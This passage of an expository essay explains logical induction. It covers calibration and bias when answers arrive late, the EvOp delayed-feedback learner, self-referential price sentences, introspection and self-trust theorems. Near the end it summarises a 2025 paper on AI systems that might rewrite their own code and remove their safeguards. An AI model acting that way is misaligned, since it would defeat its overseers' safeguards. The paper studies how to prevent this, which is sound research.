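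Conditioning also does not guarantee that an agent's credences converge, though we might have expected it to. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each a credence of 1/2. If the coin is in fact fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time they are, the agent's credences return to 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, so they never converge. A logical inductor's credence in either hypothesis has to converge, even if it has not considered that the coin might be fair.

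The Bayesian can blame the prior, which ruled out the truth, and replace it with one that allows every bias. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 10 times, then heads 100 times, and so on, with each run ten times as long as the one before. The overall share of heads then swings between about 9% and 91%, and the agent's credence that the coin favours heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. A still richer prior could include this pattern too, but an agent can't include every pattern it might meet, particularly if its surroundings contain other agents as complicated as itself.

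The most damaging objection to radical probabilism is that it is too permissive. An agent whose credence in a blue sky drops from 0.80 to 0.10 overnight, without new evidence, may have thought of something important, or its program may have a bug. If the agent didn't expect the drop, no Dutch book of the kinds above distinguishes these cases. Jeffrey gave no procedure for generating good changes of mind. Logical induction does, but its criterion applies only to the endless sequence of reports, so it can't rule out any single change. An agent that will issue only finitely many reports therefore needs another standard, such as the relative measure of incoherence or the agent's record on questions it has since answered.

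## Calibration when answers arrive late

We can judge an agent's credences by checking them against the questions it has since answered. The agent is well calibrated if its credences match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 70% of the claims it gave 70% are true. An agent can do well on this test even when its credences lag far behind the consequences of what it knows. Slow answers can also make a good agent look poorly calibrated.

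### Ten percent for a question that is already settled

Suppose an agent gives a credence of 10% to "this digit of pi is a 7" for every digit it hasn't calculated. A coherent agent would give each of these claims a credence of 0 or 1, but this agent is still well calibrated. Of the first thousand decimal digits of pi, 95 are 7s, and of the first million, 99,800 are. Nobody has proved that the share stays near 10% forever, but the digits calculated so far give no reason to doubt it.

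An agent that knew every digit would be calibrated too, since everything it was certain of would be true. Calibration therefore doesn't measure how much an agent knows. As Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, though her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A 10% credence that a digit of pi is a 7 is reasonable only if the agent can't compute that digit in time. A fast program can calculate the nth digit by day n, so a logical inductor's day-n credence that this digit is a 7 must approach the correct value, 0 or 1, as n grows. The digit in position 10^n is a better example, because on day 100 the agent has to give a credence about the 10^100th digit, and no known shortcut would let it compute that digit in time.

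### A bet that can lose

Suppose an agent prices many claims at 80 cents per $1 share, and 90% of them turn out true. Someone who buys one share in each of 100 such claims pays $80 and receives $90, so she gains 10 cents a share on average. If only 70% turned out true, she could make the same profit by selling.

Unlike a Dutch bookmaker, the buyer risks a loss. Her first five shares might all be worthless, leaving her $4 down. She profits only because the prices don't match how often such claims are true, and she can't tell that from the prices alone. An agent whose credences obey every law of probability can still misprice claims in this way.

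The logical induction criterion covers such buyers, because it counts traders as exploiting the market if their possible losses stay limited while their gains don't. Suppose a buyer never holds more than one unsettled share, and 90% of the shares she buys turn out true in the long run. She may lose money at first, but her balance eventually reaches its lowest point and then grows by about 10 cents a share. She would exploit the market, so a logical inductor can't misprice claims in this way forever.

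If she bought a share every day while the answers were delayed, she would have $800 at risk after 1,000 purchases, and the amount would keep growing. She has to buy less often or in smaller amounts, which limits which errors she can correct.

### Three theorems about bias

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems comparing the agent's credence on day n in the nth sentence of a sequence with whether that sentence is true. A program must be able to generate the sequence in polynomial time, and the background theory must prove or refute each sentence.

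Theorem 4.3.3, called both recurring calibration and simple calibration, concerns the claims whose credences fall in a given range, such as 79% to 81%. The range has soft edges because trading rules must be continuous. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, a claim at 79.1% counts half. If the total weight of the claims in the range is infinite and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to a value in the range. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in the range infinitely often.

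Calibration of this kind is easy to fake. Suppose an agent assigns a credence of 80% to each of 100 claims, and only 70 of them are true. It can then assign 80% to another 50 claims that it knows are true. This brings the total to 120 true claims out of 150, which is 80%, although the agent has made its credences worse.

Recurring unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6) is harder to satisfy by cheating, because it also covers selections such as those 50 extra claims. A selection gives each day's claim a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to infinity. An efficient program must supply the formulas for the weights, and each weight can depend continuously on the agent's prices up to that day. The bias on a selection is the weighted average of credence minus truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The theorem guarantees that the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so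 if the bias converges, its limit is 0.

This holds however late the answers arrive. Suppose that, from some day on, the share of true claims always exceeded the average credence by at least 10 percentage points. If the gap has begun by day 1,000, a trader can buy 1/99,000 of a share in every claim from day 1,001 to day 100,000, which costs at most $1. Buying a full share in every claim from day 1 to day 100,000 would gain at least $10,000, and at most $1,000 of that could come from the first 1,000 days. The trader's fractional shares therefore gain at least $9,000/99,000, or about 9 cents. The trader waits for all the answers, however long they take, and then starts again with a longer block of claims. Its gains would grow without limit while it never had more than $1 at risk, which the criterion rules out.

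The trader relies on the bias keeping the same sign. If the bias can change sign while the trader is waiting, a block that looked cheap may lose money. Recurring unbiasedness therefore doesn't prevent the bias from oscillating forever.

Unbiasedness from feedback (Theorem 4.3.8) shows that the bias does converge to 0 when the selection leaves enough time between claims. The selection must give weight only to days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, for some strictly increasing function f with f(n) greater than n. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), and to determine, within a fixed multiple of f(n+1) steps, whether the claim for day f(n) is true. An efficient program can then learn how each selected claim turned out before the agent has to price the next one.

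If the claim for day n takes n² steps to check, the selection can consist of days 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The wait is far longer for the digits of pi in positions 10^n. On day 2, the agent assigns a credence about the hundredth digit, which is easy to check by day 1,000. On day 1,000, it assigns a credence about the digit in position 10^1000, which takes more than 10^1000 steps to compute by known methods. The bias on such a selection does approach 0, but the third test would come too late for anyone to see.

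### How bias builds up while the agent waits

Suppose an agent faces groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 claims, and so on. The claims in each group are all true if a certain remote digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. The agent can't predict these digits, so it gives each claim a probability of 50% until it learns the digit for that group. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence like this to show why calibration is hard to measure.

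The table compares two versions of the agent. One learns the answer after assigning a credence to the first claim in a group, and assigns correct credences to the rest. The other learns the answer only after assigning credences to the whole group. For illustration, the digits are odd, even, even, odd and even. The bias is the average credence so far minus the share of true claims so far, in percentage points.

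| Claims in the group | Truth of the claims | Bias with early answers | Bias with late answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | +50 | +50 |
| 10 | True | 0 | −40.9 |
| 100 | True | −0.45 | −49.1 |
| 1,000 | False | 0 | +40.1 |
| 10,000 | True | −0.0045 | −41.0 |

The agent makes one 50-point error in each group when answers arrive early, and these errors soon become negligible. But if answers arrive late, it makes the same error on every claim in the group before it can correct any of them. By the time it learns the answer, it is about to assign probabilities to a group ten times as large.

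The late agent's bias returns to zero 109 claims into the group of 1,000, when 110 of the 220 claims so far are true. Recurring unbiasedness requires only that the bias keep returning to zero, which it does as long as the digits keep changing between even and odd. The agent's record looks terrible at the end of each group, even though no efficient method could have improved on 50%. A trader can't profit from these swings, because buying the whole group of 1,000 at 50 cents a share means betting $500 on a single unpredictable digit.

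The record looks better if we take only the first claim from each group. The agent then knows each answer before it assigns a probability to the next selected claim, so the feedback theorem applies. Three of the five selected claims in the table are true, a bias of −10 points. The theorem guarantees that this bias approaches 0 as the number of groups grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues reject allowing for the groups by testing conditional credences, such as the credence in the tenth claim given the truth of the first nine, because an agent usually needs its credence in the claim itself. If the agent built its credence in claim n from conditional credences, it would need 2^(n−1) of them, one for each combination of truth values for the first n − 1 claims, and many small errors could add up to a useless answer.

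### Learning with delays that keep growing

The same difficulty arises when the outcomes are random. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, consider a learner that predicts a sequence of outcomes using a list of forecasters. The learner observes some of the outcomes from time to time, but the delay can grow without limit, and some outcomes may never be observed. They want to model how someone who has seen many smaller computations could predict ones that are too large to run, such as the path of a ball through a huge physics simulation. They use random outcomes because each prediction then has a well-defined correct probability, whereas the correct probability for a digit of pi is less clear.

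The usual measure of such a learner is its regret, which is its total error minus that of the best forecaster on the list. A learner is consistent if its expected regret per prediction shrinks to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that growing delays can make consistency impossible.

In one example, the forecasters predict a fair coin once, a second fair coin ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. They see how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best prediction is always 50%, which has a squared error of 1/4 each time. Two of the forecasters are gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other of tails. Suppose the first three coins land tails, tails and heads. Over these 111 predictions, the heads gambler has a total error of 1 + 10 + 0 = 11, while the forecaster who always gives 50% has a total error of 27.75.

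The sensible forecaster's regret is therefore 16.75, or about 15% of the largest possible error. After every coin, one of the gamblers has just won a round that outweighs all the earlier ones, so at those times the average regret never falls below 15%. A learner could avoid high regret only by leaning the right way on every coin without any information about it. Giving later predictions less weight would fix this example, but not one in which the kth coin appears 10^(10^k) times.

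Their solution, an algorithm called EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree. After each one, it ignores further predictions until the outcome is known. In the coin example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin. The gamblers then have an average error of 1/2, against 1/4 for the sensible forecaster, and can't recover their losses in a single large round. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison with any rival, with a small penalty for forecasters further down the list.

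Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that on any subsequence where a forecaster on the list is optimal, EvOp's error converges to that forecaster's. A forecaster is optimal if it makes the best possible prediction from the observations so far and every outcome it predicts is eventually revealed, with probability 1. The result also requires that at least one forecaster on the list always make a prediction, and that the method of scoring errors satisfy some technical conditions, which squared error meets in the coin example.

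If the list contains only good forecasters and no optimal one, the theorem guarantees nothing. Convergence is also extremely slow, because the first ten coins take 1,111,111,111 predictions but provide only ten independent tests. The known bounds on convergence time don't apply if the outcomes come from arbitrary programs, since some of those programs never finish. EvOp also has no way to keep its credences consistent with each other, so it might give 70% to both "this program outputs 1" and its negation.

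### Claims that look random to the agent

To apply this approach to pi, we need to define when a fixed sequence looks random to a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor left this problem open. *Logical Induction* gives a definition based on the agent's own market. A sequence of provable or refutable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true claims approaches p on every selection covered by recurring unbiasedness. No efficient rule, even one that uses the agent's prices, can then pick out claims that are true more often than the rest.

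Theorem 4.4.2 states that the agent's day-n credence in the nth claim of such a sequence approaches p. Suppose p is 10% but the agent keeps returning to prices of 12 cents or more. A trader can sell shares on those days. It selects claims using only the prices, so 10% of the claims it sells are still true in the long run, and it gains at least 2 cents a share on average. It can limit its risk by spreading each block of sales over many claims and waiting for the answers.

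If no efficient rule can find a pattern in the digits of pi at positions 10^n, the agent learns to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7. Nobody has proved that no such pattern exists. If some efficient rule picked out positions where 12% of the digits were 7s, the agent's average credence on those positions would return to 12% infinitely often, and would stay close to 12% if it converged.

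The groups of claims in the table don't count as pseudorandom under this definition, because the share of true claims never converges. Theorem 4.4.5 covers them by restricting the test to patient selections, whose total weight between day n and a later day f(n) never exceeds a fixed limit. The function f can grow fast enough to allow for the delay in answers. If the digits that control the groups are unpredictable, about half of the claims in any such selection are true, and the agent's credences approach 50%. The theorem also allows the right frequency to change from day to day, as long as an efficient rule can compute it from the prices.

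Calibration may also help explain why 10% is the right credence for a claim that is already true or false. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two forecast sequences that meet a certain calibration criterion must eventually agree. He treats the agreed values as objective probabilities relative to the information the forecasts take into account. By analogy, 10% could be the right credence for a reasoner limited to fast computations, while a reasoner who could calculate the digit should give 0 or 1.

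### What conditioning guarantees about calibration

Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns a coherent forecaster who predicts one event each day and learns the outcome before the next forecast. Her forecasts are her conditional credences given everything she has observed. Suppose we select test days by any rule that uses only information available when she makes each forecast. She assigns probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between her average forecast on those days and the share of events that occur tends to zero.

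To prove this, Dawid considers the difference between each outcome, 1 or 0, and its forecast. The forecaster expects each difference to average 0, given what she knows beforehand. He divides the difference on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, then adds the results. Each difference has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem then implies that the sum converges with probability 1. The sum can converge only if the ordinary average of the differences approaches 0.

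The theorem describes the forecaster's confidence in her record but doesn't guarantee that she will be calibrated. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

If the forecaster's hypotheses include the process that produces the weather, her forecasts become calibrated under mild conditions. Otherwise they may not. Suppose she treats rain as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, but each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Her forecasts approach 50%, and about half of all days are rainy, so she seems to be calibrated. But on days that follow rain, it rains 80% of the time, and she still forecasts about 50%. A logical inductor couldn't keep making the same mistake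 about a sequence of mathematical claims if an efficient program could find out in time whether the previous claim was true.

A coherent forecaster can't simply correct such an error when she notices it. Suppose that, over many days, 80% of the temperatures have been above the value she considered equally likely to be too high or too low. She must still assign a 50% probability to the next temperature exceeding the value she chooses, because she was certain from the start that no such bias would last. Dawid argues that she should treat her beliefs like a statistical model and revise them when they fit badly, but he accepts that this is incoherent. He writes that the conflict has made him less confident that coherence is universally applicable. Kadane is less troubled. He finds it reasonable to expect calibration in the infinitely far future, and he doubts that anyone could specify in advance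 how they would respond to every possible discovery.

Late answers weaken even the forecaster's confidence in her own calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider events that are exchangeable, meaning that her credences don't depend on their order. If she forecasts them without learning any outcomes, she expects to be calibrated only if she regards them as independent. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and she considers the two equally likely. She gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, but she is sure the share of heads in a long series will be near 30% or 70%. The late agent in the table is in a similar position, so its poor record isn't specific to logical induction.

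No forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) imagines that the real chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is at most 50%, the chance of rain is 50 points higher, and otherwise it is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% makes the chance of rain 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%. Belot notes that an adversary who responds to forecasts in this way can defeat even a very weak standard, which requires calibration only on two sets of days, those with forecasts of at least 50% and those with forecasts below 50%. The adversary can make it stay dry whenever the forecast is at least 50% and rain whenever it is lower. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), the sequences on which a given method is calibrated are also rare in a topological sense, although Bayesian forecasters are certain of being calibrated.

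This adversary works like program d, which computes a credence and then does the opposite. Garrabrant and colleagues can still guarantee unbiasedness because they require selection rules to be continuous, while the adversary's response jumps when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose the nth claim is true exactly when the agent's day-n price for it is below 50 cents. Every claim priced above 50 cents is then false, so a rule that counted all of these claims in full would show a bias of more than 50 points forever. A continuous rule gives very little weight to a claim priced at 50.01 cents. The agent satisfies the theorem by moving its prices so close to 50 cents that the total weight of the claims above that price stays finite.

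## Questions about the agent's own beliefs

An adversary can make an agent's forecasts wrong by waiting for each forecast and then doing the opposite. Some sentences about the agent's own credences can make its forecasts wrong without an adversary. Let S be the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", where the price is the agent's credence, as in the market for logical facts. We can write S with the same device that let program d compute its own number.

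S is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Suppose the agent knows enough to work out that price. If the price is below 50 cents, say 30, then S follows from what the agent knows, and immediate propagation requires a price of $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, S is false, and immediate propagation requires a price of 0. In both cases the required price differs from the actual one, so no price meets the requirement.

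This problem is worse than the one with the lamp, where the right credences exist as a mathematical function and an agent with a device that solved the halting problem could report them all. No device can help with S, because there is no right credence for S today.

The contradiction arises only if the agent's theory and observations determine its price. They always do if the agent is a program, since the background theory proves the output of every program that halts. If the agent isn't a program, the contradiction requires it to see its own report as it issues it. Otherwise, it could price S at 30 cents without contradiction, because neither S nor its negation would follow from what it knew.

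Logicians have found a similar conflict using very few axioms. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) examines the principle that an agent who is certain of something is also certain of being certain of it. Let L be the sentence "this sentence does not have probability 1". The agent is certain that if L has probability 1, L is false. If it were certain of L, by the principle it would also be certain that L has probability 1, and therefore that L is false. It can't be certain of both L and its negation, so L doesn't have probability 1. That is what L states, so we have proved L. An agent that is certain of everything we can prove this way must then give L probability 1, which contradicts what we just proved.

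The last step requires the agent to be certain of conclusions that we drew from the principle. If the agent merely obeys the principle, the argument shows only that L is true and that the agent isn't certain of L.

*How to express self-referential probability* avoids the contradiction by allowing some sentences to have only a range of probabilities, which may run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't help an agent that has to name a single price for S.

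### Adding a date

If an agent propagates consequences gradually, S can be changed to refer to its price on a particular day. Let S₁₀₀ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day 100 is below 50 cents". If its price on day 100 is 49 cents, S₁₀₀ is true and stays true, so its price can rise towards $1 once the deductive process releases a proof of what the day-100 price was. If its price on day 100 is 51 cents, S₁₀₀ is false, and its price can later fall to 0. The day-100 price is wrong in both cases, but later prices can be right because S₁₀₀ refers only to the price on day 100.

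A program d can compute the day-100 price of "program d outputs 0" and then do the opposite of what that price predicts. The day-100 price is then wrong, but later prices can correct the error because d doesn't use them. The correction may take a long time, since a proof of d's output has to include the whole search for the day-100 prices. Another version of d can make the day-101 price of its own output wrong in the same way. But a program that tried to contradict every day's price would have to wait for infinitely many prices before it output anything, so it would never produce an output.

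A sentence can also refer to the limit of its own prices, for example "the price of this sentence converges to less than 50 cents". If the theory proved this sentence, a logical inductor's price for it would converge to $1, and the sentence would be false. If the theory refuted it, the price would converge to $0, and the sentence would be true. A theory without false theorems can therefore neither prove nor refute the sentence, so no proof ever corrects its price, which converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

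### Why the price approaches 50 cents

Adding dates removes the contradiction, but the agent still has to assign Sₙ a price on day n. The paradox resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues (4.11.2) describes how that price behaves as n grows. Let p be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let the nth sentence state that its own price on day n is below p. A logical inductor's day-n price for the nth sentence then converges to p.

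To see why, suppose a trader buys one share of Sₙ on day n if the price is 48 cents or less, a shrinking fraction of a share between 48 and 49 cents, and nothing above 49 cents. Every sentence it buys is true, because the price was below 50 cents, so it gains at least 51 cents per share. It buys again only after the previous sentence is proved, so it never risks more than 49 cents. If the price kept returning to 48 cents or less, the trader's gains would grow without limit.

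A second trader does the reverse, selling when the price is above 52 cents. Other pairs of traders use narrower margins, so the price must approach 50 cents. Since trading formulas must be continuous, no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks someone about the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim less than 80%". If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, they have a reason to doubt it, and if they become doubtful, they have a reason to believe it. Their credence ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

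A logical inductor does the same with sentences whose threshold is 80 cents. Recurring unbiasedness implies that the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. At those times, the price has been slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five, and at 80 cents or slightly above on the rest. No efficient trader can predict on which days the price will be below 80 cents well enough to keep profiting.

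### What the agent knows about its current credences

Most questions about an agent's credences aren't paradoxical. One example is whether the agent's price for some sentence is between 60 and 80 cents today. A logical inductor may get this badly wrong on any particular day, but the introspection theorem (4.11.1) guarantees that it learns to answer such questions.

The theorem concerns a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. The limits aₙ and bₙ may depend on the agent's prices, through formulas that such a program supplies. We choose margins δₙ that are positive, shrink to 0, and can also be computed in polynomial time. Then there are positive errors εₙ, which also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

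- If the price of the nth sentence is strictly between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the agent's credence in "today's price of the nth sentence is between aₙ and bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price isn't strictly between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, that credence is below εₙ.

With limits of 60 and 80 cents and a margin of 1 cent, a price of 70 cents makes the agent nearly certain that the price is between the limits, and a price of 85 cents makes the agent nearly certain that the price is outside them. At 79.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing. We can choose how quickly the margins shrink, but the theorem doesn't specify how quickly the errors shrink.

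The agent can know today's prices today, even though it finds them only at the end of a long search, because the traders' formulas can use those prices. For example, one trader buys shares in "today's price is between 60 and 80 cents" whenever the price in question is well inside that range and a share costs less than 95 cents. The trader can't lose, although it has to wait for the deductive process to confirm the price. Traders like this push the agent's credences about its own prices towards the truth. Their purchases have to increase gradually from zero as the price moves inward from 60 or 80 cents, which is why the theorem needs margins.

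The margins also let the agent know its own prices approximately, even for a paradoxical sentence such as Sₙ, defined as "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The agent becomes nearly certain that this price is between 49 and 51 cents, but it stays about 50% confident that the price is below 50 cents, because that claim is Sₙ itself. The same holds for any fixed margin around 50 cents, however narrow.

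An agent can also ask whether its own axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, if they are, the agent can't prove it from them. But for any computable function f, however fast-growing, a logical inductor's credence on day n that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms approaches 1 as n grows (Theorem 4.9.2). A method that trusted every theory until it found a contradiction would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories before it can find their contradictions. If a fast program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. When proofs can be of any length, the inductor's credence that its own axioms are consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

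### Expecting to change one's mind

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and will calculate the digit tomorrow. The agent is certain that its credence tomorrow will be either 0% or 100%, not 10%. But it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its credence will be 100%, so its expected credence tomorrow is 10%, the same as today's.

To prove something similar for logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues first define the agent's expected value for a quantity such as tomorrow's price. The usual method multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, but this can give an impossible value while credences are still incoherent. Suppose an agent has 90% credence that a price is between 50 and 75 cents, and 90% credence that it is between 75 cents and $1. Counting each range at its lower end gives an expected price of 0.9 × 50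 + 0.9 × 75, or 112.5 cents, although no price can exceed $1.

The agent's expected value for a quantity is the average of its credences that the quantity exceeds each of several evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose tomorrow's price will be between $0 and $1, and the agent's credences that it will exceed 0, 25, 50 and 75 cents are 100%, 90%, 60% and 10%. The expected price is then 65 cents. An expected price calculated this way always lies between $0 and $1, and the agent makes it more precise by using n thresholds on day n.

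On day n, the agent has a credence in the nth sentence and an expectation of what that credence will be on a later day f(n), such as n + 1, 2n or 2^n. The difference between the two approaches 0 as n grows (Theorem 4.12.2, no expected net update). The same is true of the agent's expected value for a quantity (Theorem 4.12.1). Any lasting gap would let a trader profit, as the bookmaker did from the agent who expected its credence to fall from 70% to an average of 60%.

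Philosophers call this requirement Reflection, and it isn't reasonable for every change of belief. *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a psychedelic pill that changes a person's beliefs arbitrarily. Someone about to take the pill has no reason to match today's credences to the ones it will produce. People can trust the results of their own careful thinking without trusting every belief they later hold. The theorems about logical inductors avoid this problem because they concern the prices that the algorithm computes, which may differ from those a damaged computer would print.

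### When to trust a later credence

An agent's current credence can equal the average credence it expects to have later, even if it distrusts that later credence. Suppose its credence in X is 50%, and it expects tomorrow's credence to be either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The average equals its current credence, as it should. But the agent might also believe that X is false if tomorrow's credence is 90% and true if it is 10%. It would then expect more thinking to mislead it.

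Strong self-trust, the deference to later credences that Demski came to prefer to conditioning, rules this out. *Radical Probabilism* notes that this requirement is slightly too strong, and a version of the 50-cent sentence shows why. Let X be "the price of this sentence tomorrow will be below 50 cents". Today's credence in X should be 0 given that tomorrow's price will be exactly 50 cents, because X is then false, and 1 given that the price will be 49 cents, because X is then true. Deferring to tomorrow's price would be a mistake in both cases.

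The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) avoids the mistake by using a gradual threshold. Let p be the threshold and δ the margin. The weight w is 0 if the agent's later credence in X is p or less, 1 if it is p + δ or more, and rises steadily in between. Count X as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then today's expected value of X × w is at least p times today's expected value of w, apart from an error that shrinks to 0. Roughly, the agent's credence in X today, conditional on its later being more than 95% confident of X, is at least 95%.

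The proof uses a stronger version of no expected net update (Theorem 4.12.3), which lets the agent replace X with its later credence in X when taking the expected value of X × w. That later credence is above p whenever w is above 0, so the expected value of X × w is at least p times the expected value of w.

If p is 49% and the margin is tiny, nearly all later prices of the 50-cent sentence count in full, and the agent's credence of about 50% satisfies the theorem. If p is 50% and the margin is 1 cent, a later price of 50.0001 cents has a weight of only 0.0001, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0 and the conflict disappears.

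For the same reason, the theorem can be uninformative about ordinary sentences. If the agent thinks it will almost certainly never be 95% confident of X, both sides are again close to 0. The theorem then barely constrains what the agent believes about X in that unlikely case.

### Credences without dates

Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". One common response is to discuss the truth of each language's sentences only in a richer language. Another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but this can leave many sentences of interest undefined, not just the paradoxical ones. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a third approach by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their paper "Definability of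 Truth in Probabilistic Logic" adds a symbol for the agent's own credences to the language instead of a truth predicate.

Ideally, an agent's credence in a sentence would lie strictly between a and b exactly when the agent is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this is impossible. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 1". Under the proposed rule, the agent's credence in G is below 1 exactly when the agent is certain that it is below 1. But being certain of that is the same as being certain of G, so the agent's credence in G would be below 1 exactly when it equals 1, which is a contradiction.

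Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only the requirement that if the agent's credence is strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it is. The converse can fail. The sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 50%" must then have a credence of exactly 50%. If the credence were higher, the agent would be certain that it was higher, and so certain that the sentence was false. If it were lower, the agent would be certain that the sentence was true. At 50%, the agent is certain that its credence is within any range around 50%, such as 49.9% to 50.1%, however narrow, but not that it is exactly 50%.

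The one-way rule also makes the agent certain of G, and therefore certain that its credence in G is below 1. That credence is 1, so the agent is wrong about it, but by less than any positive fraction.

The proof that such credences exist starts with any coherent assignment and lists the intervals that contain each of its values. It then maps that assignment to the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list. The required assignment is one that is certain of its own list. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send each point to a set of points, guarantees that one exists. The proof doesn't provide a way to find it. If the background theory includes Peano arithmetic, no program can compute such an assignment, because it is coherent and gives every theorem credence 1.

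A logical inductor also gives the 50-cent sentences a credence near 50%, but its errors are finite and shrink over time, rather than being infinitely small. Because the sentences have dates, it later learns whether each was true, whereas the credence of 50% in the undated sentence is permanent. The undated agent can obey the one-way rule but can't be certain of the general claim that it does, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. The same is true of the principle about being certain of one's certainty.

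### When the agent could change its later beliefs

An agent that trusts its later credences has no reason to replace them with today's. Suppose its credence in X is 70%, and it expects tomorrow's credence to be 90% with probability 3/4 and 10% with probability 1/4. If it trusts those later credences, it expects a squared error of 0.09 from tomorrow's credence and 0.21 from today's, so it expects that freezing its beliefs would make them less accurate.

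Sentences about the agent's own reports can be an exception. One example is a series of sentences that are each true exactly when their own price is below 80 cents. If the agent always reported slightly less than 80 cents, every sentence would be true and its squared error would be about 0.04. When 80% of them are true at prices near 80 cents, as repeatedly happens with a logical inductor, the average error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. A logical inductor can't keep reporting just under 80 cents, because traders would profit by buying every sentence. An agent that cared only about accuracy would therefore want to override its later reports on these sentences.

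*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. The paper is mainly concerned with AI systems that might rewrite their own code and remove their safeguards. It also aims for trust that doesn't depend on predicting the later self's decisions, since a realistic agent still has to do some thinking when it faces a new situation.

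Their main theorem is about an agent that follows updateless decision theory. For each situation it might face, this agent chooses the action with the highest expected value according to its original credences. It knows it will choose later actions this way, but it doesn't need to know which ones. Under five assumptions, it never strictly prefers an action that modifies its later choices. One assumption is that rewards depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. The 80-cent sentences can violate this assumption unless we count the agent's reports as behaviour. Another assumption is that each modification changes only one later choice.

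Demski and colleagues consider it an especially strong assumption that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it had already worked out what to choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The framework of Christiano and his co-authors could handle these consistently, but Demski and colleagues point out that the framework isn't computationally feasible. They propose starting from logical induction instead. However, updateless decision theory relies on the agent's original credences, and a logical inductor's early credences can be almost arbitrary. Also, on any given day a logical inductor assigns credences to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all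 those credences would be far longer than any sentence on which it has a credence, so the agent has no considered credence about its own complete state of belief.

In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extending each day's credences to these longer sentences, so that the agent's changes of mind become conditioning again. Demski and colleagues haven't proved a more realistic theorem about trust, but they conjecture that a version of this proposal would support one, given further conditions on how credences in short sentences carry over to long ones.
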